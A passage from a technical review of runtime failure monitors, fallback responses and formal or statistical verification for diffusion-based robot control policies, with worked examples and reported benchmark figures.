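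Failure detection adds little delay at run time. ReAP's predictor added about 14 milliseconds to a π0.5 query, raising it from 67.07 to 81.16 milliseconds. FAIL-Detect's score added about 10 milliseconds, while the consistency test and FIPER, which draw 32 samples, each added nearly 160. ReAP's detector for current images takes 9.72 milliseconds and can run without waiting for the policy.

On three real tasks with 40 test runs each, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. ReAP ran live on the robot, but Liu and colleagues only recorded its alarms and let the robot continue, so the tests don't show how many failures an alarm could have prevented.

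### PATCH: watching the path of the arm

A monitor that looks at the whole image can react to a bag on the far side of the table. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, use the action chunk to decide where to look:

1. Compute the path that the gripper will follow under the current chunk, and project it into the image from an overhead camera as a corridor.
2. Predict how each patch of the image should look if the run is going normally.
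3. Mark patches that differ from the prediction, and discount changes caused by the robot's own motion.
4. Raise an alarm if unexplained changes persist inside the corridor.

A "memory" stops an obstacle from gradually becoming part of the expected scene. The system stores the predicted patch instead of the observed one wherever something unexpected appears.

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on 400 recorded stretches of towel folding and cup placing. It detected most lasting obstructions in the corridor and gave fewer false alarms than the other monitors in response to clutter elsewhere or brief obstructions. The tests used ACT rather than a diffusion policy, but the method should also work with diffusion policies because it needs only an action chunk.

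This test labels a hand that briefly enters the work area as a case where the monitor should not raise an alarm. That makes sense for avoiding needless interruptions, but the robot's arm might hit the hand while it is there. PATCH therefore can't replace a filter that checks for collisions with people.

### Confident mistakes

Monitors that look for inconsistent actions often miss failures in which the policy consistently chooses the wrong ones. When Agia and colleagues tested such failures, the consistency test caught only 44%. Adding the video check raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The video check takes 14 seconds, which may be fast enough for failures that develop slowly, such as a robot stalling or drifting off, but is far too slow to stop an arm moving towards someone's face.

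Confident mistakes could be common in policies trained on little data, which tend to replay a stored motion or settle on a single action even when the input is unfamiliar. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that the policy is working correctly. FIPER can miss these mistakes because it raises an alarm only when the image is unfamiliar and the sampled chunks disagree. Letting either sign trigger the alarm would catch them, but would also cause the false alarms in the last two rows of FIPER's table.

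Image-based scores can flag a strange scene even when the policy is confident, but they may miss a mistake in a scene that looks normal. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied less on the camera images than on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open. Agia (2026), *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a dissertation that builds on the consistency test, similarly warns that changes in the surroundings may be subtle and failures can be abrupt.

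### What happens after the alarm

An alarm protects people only if the robot has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. An arm can usually stop, but a drone or a walking robot needs a verified fallback. Stopping can also ruin a task halfway through, for example when two arms are passing an object between them.

PATCH includes a simple procedure for this. The robot first holds its position and grip. If it has a skill that can clear the obstruction without letting go, it uses that skill. Otherwise, the system asks a second robot for help, or a person if that isn't possible. The original policy resumes once the corridor has stayed clear for a set time. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on real arms, but holding still is safe only when the arm and its load are stable.

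Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GUARD* that the usual responses, such as retrying or moving back to a familiar position, don't work for a robot hand turning a screwdriver, because the fingers are in constant contact with the object. Their method uses FAIL-Detect's score as a penalty at every step instead of waiting for an alarm. It trains a value function on that penalty and a reward for success, then uses the function's gradient to steer each denoising step, so the robot can avoid actions that would lead to unfamiliar states later.

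On four simulated hand tasks, GUARD succeeded in 96% of runs under normal conditions and 80% with disturbed dynamics, 21 and 20 percentage points above the best competing method. It also raised success by 40 and 25 points on two real screwdriver tasks. The method needed 3,600 further practice episodes per simulated task, which would be risky to collect on real hardware. It also relies on a kind of gradient guidance that can push actions outside the training distribution. Gupta and colleagues limit this risk by training five value functions and lowering the value estimate where they disagree.

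### Monitoring conventional policies

FAIL-Detect's observation score doesn't depend on the policy's actions, so it would work for a conventional RL policy that uses a camera. The consistency test compares overlapping predictions, so it wouldn't work for such a policy, which outputs one action at a time. OpenVLA also outputs one action at a time, although it learned by imitation, so Liu and colleagues couldn't run the consistency test on it. To run FIPER, they had to fit a Gaussian to a few sampled actions and draw more actions from that Gaussian.

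Measuring uncertainty takes less computation for a conventional policy with a Gaussian output, because the entropy follows directly from the spread. But that spread may partly reflect how much exploration the training encouraged. The value network is also already available, and Xu and colleagues mention earlier work that predicted failures with a value function trained alongside an imitation policy. In offline RL, however, value networks tend to overestimate unfamiliar actions, so the estimate may be highest when it should be low enough to signal a likely failure.

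A monitor could use an ensemble of value networks and score each situation by how much their estimates differ, since the estimates tend to differ where data are scarce. This could apply to both conventional and diffusion policies. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison because of the computation they require, and because random-network scores like FIPER's had done better in earlier work.

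None of these studies monitored a conventional RL policy on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether being able to draw many samples makes diffusion policies easier to monitor. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because the consistency test depends entirely on such samples and was the least accurate of the four monitors on all three policies where it could run.

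## Can they be verified before use, and is that harder than for conventional RL policies?

Verification means proving mathematically, before a robot runs, that it will stay safe from every starting state in a given set. A runtime monitor can raise an alarm only after a run has begun. Researchers have produced such proofs for small conventional neural controllers, but nobody appears to have published one for an ordinary diffusion planner or diffusion policy. Some have verified simpler systems built around diffusion planners or policies.

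### What a proof covers

Let $f$ be a model of the robot's motion, $\pi$ the policy, and $w_t$ a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The robot then moves according to

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\pi(s_t),w_t\big).$$

The engineer chooses a set of starting states, a set of possible disturbances, a safe region and a number of steps. The proof must show that the state stays in the safe region for that many steps, for every starting state and every sequence of disturbances from those sets. The proof is about the model $f$, so it applies to the real robot only if the set of disturbances is large enough to cover the model's errors.

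*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts verification with falsification, which searches for a run that breaks the rules. Falsification is good at finding faults, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove there are none.

Many verification tools check only one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The tool checks that the policy never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within the expected noise. Such checks are useful, but a policy can pass them at every step and still drift into danger over a long run.

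### Bounding a network and passing the bounds on

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, note that for general nonlinear systems no algorithm can work out exactly which states are reachable. Like the reachability checks described earlier, verification tools therefore compute a larger set. Most follow the same loop:

1. Start with the set of possible states.
2. Compute a set that contains every action the network could output for those states.
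3. Compute a set that contains every state the machine could pass through before the next action.
4. Check that this set stays clear of the unsafe region, and repeat from its final moment.

If the sets stay clear throughout, the system is safe. If one of them touches the unsafe region, the result is usually inconclusive.

In step 2, the tool goes through the network layer by layer. Many networks use the function $\max(0,z)$, which bends at zero. If the tool's bounds on $z$ are −1 and 1, it can replace the function with a straight band from $z/2$ to $z/2+1/2$. The band always contains the true value, but it is half a unit high, and that added uncertainty carries into the bounds for later layers.

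Feedback between the controller and the machine also loosens the computed bounds. Suppose the next state is $s+u$ and the controller outputs $u=-0.5s$. If $s$ starts between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that tracks only the ranges of $s$ and $u$, and ignores that $u$ depends on $s$, computes −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed one ±58. Wang and colleagues' tool, POLAR-Express, avoids much of this overestimation by describing each quantity as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small error interval.

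POLAR-Express was tested on a conventional neural controller, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, that steers a simulated spacecraft towards a docking point. It proved in under a minute that the spacecraft stays below a speed limit that depends on its position. The proof covers 120 control steps and every starting position with both coordinates between 24 and 26, at a fixed initial velocity.

A simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables was much harder. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the proof took about nine minutes. None of the six other tools completed the proof. One stopped after five hours without completing the first control step, and another returned sets that did not contain the simulated flights. An error of that kind would invalidate a proof, so engineers have to trust the verification software as well as the mathematics.

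### What denoising adds

For a task with 50 decisions, a conventional policy needs 50 network evaluations, while a diffusion policy with 20 denoising steps needs $20\times50=1{,}000$. A verification tool has to carry its bounds through all of them. If each evaluation made the computed set 1% too wide, the final set would be too wide by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx1.6$ for the conventional policy and $1.01^{1000}\approx21{,}000$ for the diffusion policy. Real errors don't grow this regularly, but the example shows how a loss of precision that is acceptable for a conventional policy can make the bounds for a diffusion policy useless.

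Guidance makes verification harder because it adds a second prediction or the gradient of a second network to every denoising step. Action chunks help because a robot that executes eight actions per chunk needs only seven decisions for 50 control steps, or 140 network evaluations at 20 per decision. But the physical uncertainty has longer to grow within each chunk.

The initial noise also complicates verification, because a proof without exceptions must hold for every noise vector and Gaussian noise is unbounded. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) notes that when unbounded noise acts directly on a machine, the reachable states fill the whole space. In a diffusion policy, the noise passes through the network first, and the software can clip the resulting actions to a permitted range. But a proof that allows for every action in that range doesn't depend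 on what the network has learned.

An engineer could instead cut the noise off at, say, four standard deviations. A chunk of 16 actions with seven numbers each takes 112 noise values, and about 0.7% of ordinary draws include at least one value beyond that cutoff. Over 50 decisions, about 30% of runs would include such a draw. The proof therefore applies only if the robot also uses the truncated noise.

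Truncating the noise doesn't always make a safety proof possible. Soh and Lim showed that some noise vectors can lead to forbidden actions between two valid routes. If those vectors lie within the cutoff, the claim that the policy is safe for every allowed vector is false, so no tool can prove it. Permanently fixing one noise vector would remove the extra input and make the policy deterministic, but it would also remove the alternative samples that some safety filters rely on.

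The networks are also far bigger. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) report in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that verification tools scale to a few hundred neurons, whereas generative planners often have millions of parameters. They tried the standard method on a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, which is tiny by current standards. The computed set grew without limit, although the simulated trajectories stayed within bounds.

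### How much of this is due to size?

Large networks are hard to verify whether or not they use diffusion. A conventional RL policy that reads camera images through a large encoder is also far beyond today's verification tools, so it would be unfair to blame denoising alone if a 100-million-parameter diffusion policy is harder to verify than the spacecraft controller.

Verification of conventional RL policies is still limited. The benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues compare use small, fully connected networks for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated craft, and these benchmarks test single decisions under sensor noise. There is no standard benchmark for whole runs. Verification is NP-hard even for networks built from $\max(0,z)$ functions, and the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with network size. Marzari and colleagues list Transformers, which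 many robot models use, as an open problem, and their table of tools includes none for diffusion policies.

Both kinds of policy are also harder to verify when they take images as input. A proof about every starting state requires a description of what the camera would show in each one, under every kind of lighting the proof should cover, and those images are hard to write down as a set.

The fairest way to isolate the effect of diffusion is to keep the network the same. Verifying the spacecraft controller over 120 control steps involves 240 hidden layers. If a network of that size were used as a denoiser with 20 steps and chose a new action at every control step, verification would involve 4,800 hidden layers, plus fresh noise at every decision. Diffusion therefore makes small networks much harder to verify, but it hardly matters at present for large image-based networks, which can't be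 verified with or without it.

This suggests using diffusion only in training, as DRCORL does. If the resulting Gaussian policy is small and the robot always takes its mean action, existing verification tools apply to it as they would to any other conventional policy.

### Certifying stored plans

Nath and colleagues avoid the planner altogether. They verify a small network that steers the machine along a plan, and they do so for one fixed plan at a time. Before the robot is used, their method builds a library:

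1. Sample a plan from the diffusion model, and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. Connect a model of the machine to the tracking controller, whose inputs are the differences between the current state and the next few points of the plan.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach at each time step, for all starts in a chosen region and all disturbances up to a chosen size.
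4. If these sets avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region, store the plan and its sets. Otherwise discard them.

When the robot is running, the diffusion model generates a new plan as usual. The software then finds the stored plan closest to it, and the tracking controller follows the stored one.

By step 3 the plan is a list of numbers, so the calculation doesn't involve the diffusion model. The tracking controller can be very small because it only corrects deviations. In most tests it had two hidden layers of eight neurons. RAIL's checks work on a similar principle but run while the robot is moving, whereas here the heavy computation is finished beforehand.

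The certificate covers the stored plan, the tracking controller, the modelled dynamics, the starting region and the disturbance bound, all for a known arrangement of obstacles. It doesn't cover the diffusion model or any plan outside the library. The robot would follow a certified route even if the planner produced nonsense, which is good for safety, but the robot also can't respond to a new situation with a new motion.

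Nath and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane past a round obstacle. They sampled 126 plans from a diffusion planner. The tracking controller raised the share of safe runs to 94.4%, from 78.5% when the quadrotor followed the plans without feedback. For 108 plans from a flow-matching planner, the share rose from 68.5% to 81.5%. With certified plans, 100% of runs were safe for every start within 15 centimetres of the nominal position in each direction.

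That last figure covers only the plans in the library, all of which passed certification, while the percentages for sampled plans are averages over everything the planner produced. Much of the gain therefore comes from discarding plans that failed. Nath and colleagues don't report the share of plans that failed certification, which would show how restrictive the method is.

Certifying a plan took about two minutes on average for this quadrotor and 36 minutes for a three-dimensional one with 12 state variables. Once the sets exist, checking them against a new obstacle layout takes about 0.12 seconds. The software can therefore drop stored plans that have become unsafe, provided it knows where the obstacles are and some plans are left.

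How large must the library be? If the planner has probability $p$ of producing a plan close to the one it has just proposed, then after $C$ samples the library contains a close match with probability at least

$$1-e^{-pC}.$$

The theorem assumes that there are no disturbances and that all sufficiently close plans can also be certified. For $p=0.05$, 60 samples give a 95% chance. For a rare manoeuvre with $p=0.001$, the same chance requires about 3,000 samples, or roughly four days of computation at two minutes per sample. The library is therefore most likely to lack the unusual motions that an emergency might require.

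The team also ran the method on a physical wheeled robot, which stayed within the computed sets. Its plans came from a vision-language model instead of a diffusion planner, and the tracking controller had not been trained on such plans. This fits the idea that the certificate doesn't depend on where a plan comes from.

### Generating actions in one step

Another approach is to shorten the chain of denoising steps until analysis becomes possible. Lauzier, Girard and Ferland (2025), in *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies*, study a policy that performs one denoising step, acts on the result, and continues denoising while the machine moves. For a machine with one state variable that follows $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, and a demonstrator who chooses $u=-Kx$ with random spread $\sigma$, they can do the mathematics by hand. If the machine is unstable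 when left alone ($A>0$), the combined system is stable when the demonstrator's own control is stable and

$$\sigma < g\sqrt{\alpha/A}.$$

Here $g$ sets the strength of the denoising, and $\alpha$ is the amount of diffusion time that passes per unit of execution time. With $g=\alpha=1$ and $A=2$, the spread of the demonstrations must be below 0.71. Above that, the score pulls the action towards the right value too slowly to keep up with the machine.

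The result is exact, but it applies only to linear systems and leaves out the random noise in the denoising steps, as Lauzier and colleagues acknowledge. Stability means only that the system settles where it should, so it could still hit something on the way.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly verifying a generative policy. Its flow-matching policy generates ten actions in one step. The flow starts from the encoded camera image instead of random noise, so the policy has no unbounded input. Huang, Zhang and colleagues ask how much the actions can change if the camera has moved slightly.

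The method leaves the image encoder out of the verification, because passing bounds through it would take too much computation and make them too loose. Instead, it measures how far small camera movements shift the encoded image, which a bottleneck has compressed to 32 numbers, and draws a box around the shifted encodings. A verification tool then computes a set containing every action that the rest of the network could output for points in the box. During training, a penalty on the width of this set pushes the network towards behaviour that is easier to bound.

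In a test of the policy, a simulated arm had to put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer, with the camera turned by up to 1 degree and shifted by up to 1 millimetre along each axis. The training penalty reduced the 99% bound on the change in the actions from 0.191 to 0.111, in the units of the robot's commands. The arm still succeeded in at least 85% of runs.

The experiment also gives a rare measurement of how loose such bounds are. With the penalty, the computed set was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change that a deliberate attack could find. With three other training methods, it was more than 500 times as wide. If bounds can be this loose after a single step through a small network, they would probably be too loose to be useful after 20 steps of an ordinarily trained denoiser.

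This result does not prove that the policy is safe. The 99% bound comes from conformal calibration on 200 simulated starts, so it is a statistical guarantee for new starts and camera positions from the same distribution. It limits how much the actions change at given states, but a small change could still cause a collision, and the original actions might have been unsafe anyway. The method also worked less well elsewhere, with the specially trained policy reaching 85% success on only three of ten tasks.

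The generative policy with which Huang and colleagues succeeded needs only one evaluation, has no random input, and the part that the tool analyses is small. It therefore has almost none of the features that make diffusion hard to verify.

### Guarantees from testing

If a proof is infeasible, an engineer can run the system many times and count failures. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a formal version called *statistical model checking*, which uses simulated runs to estimate how often a property holds and how far off that estimate might be. It treats the policy as a black box, so the statistical reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of denoising steps.

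If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=1\%$ and $n=299$, that is just under 5%, so an engineer who sees 299 runs without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. At the same confidence, showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free runs, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Physical tests are usually much smaller, and 20 failure-free runs only show that the rate is below 14%.

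This kind of test is slower for a diffusion policy but no weaker. At 0.1 seconds per decision, as in the original Diffusion Policy, 299 runs of 50 decisions take 25 minutes of computation. Three million runs would take 173 days on one graphics card, compared with a few weeks for a policy that needs one network evaluation per decision instead of ten.

Testing can easily miss rare failures. Nath and colleagues simulated a quadrotor a million times and found seven collisions. At that rate, a quadrotor that flies 1,000 times a day would crash about once every five months, yet a test of 10,000 flights would most likely find no collisions. They argue that their computed reachable set revealed the danger at once because it overlapped the obstacle. The overlap alone wouldn't prove that a collision was possible, because the computed set is larger than the true one, but the seven collisions confirm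 that it was.

The figure of 1% is also an average over the tested conditions. Suppose a robot always fails when it starts in one corner of the room, and 0.5% of the test runs start there. It would have a 22% chance of passing all 299 runs, and the claim "below 1%" would be correct, but it would understate the risk to somebody who works in that corner. An attempt to prove the robot safe from all starting states would have failed.

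The claim no longer holds when conditions change. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that conclusions from simulated tests depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are. If 5% of real runs take place in conditions the tests left out, and the robot fails in all of those runs, its overall failure rate could be almost 6% even though it passed every test. The claim also no longer holds if an engineer changes the guidance strength or the number of denoising steps after the test.

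Using the same test to choose between versions also weakens the claim. Suppose a team trains ten policies that each fail 1% of the time, and gives each one the 299-run test. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should choose a policy first and then test it on new runs.

### Learning the reachable set from data

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, combine reachable sets with statistical testing. Despite the title, their diffusion model doesn't control anything. They use it to analyse a system whose equations are unknown, as follows:

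1. Record many independent runs of the system.
2. Train a diffusion model on the states that occur at each moment.
3. Score any state by adding a little noise to it and measuring how badly the network predicts that noise. Like the restoration gap, the score is low for familiar states.
4. Use separate runs to choose a threshold for each moment, so that very few states that really occur score above it. The states below the threshold form the estimated reachable set.

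In the tests, the method guarantees with at least 80% confidence that the estimated set for every moment misses at most 0.1% of the states that occur then. On a driven oscillator with two state variables, the overlap between estimated and observed sets scored 0.887, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.381 for an older method based on polynomials. The newer method also ran on a planar quadrotor and on a chemical reaction whose state consists of 8,192 numbers, far too many for a grid.

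The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the diffusion model is. When Huang and colleagues trained it on only ten runs of the oscillator, the share of missed states stayed at 0.08%, but the overlap fell to 0.07 because the estimated set was far too large. A poor model is therefore more likely to produce a set too large to be useful than one that is dangerous because it misses states.

In principle, an engineer could apply this method to a robot that runs a diffusion policy, since it needs only recorded runs. It would need a great many, though (the oscillator test used a million), all recorded in the conditions where the robot will work. The guarantee is also weaker for whole runs, because the 0.1% figure applies to each moment separately. The oscillator test has 300 moments, so up to 30% of runs could leave the estimated set at some point without contradicting the guarantee.
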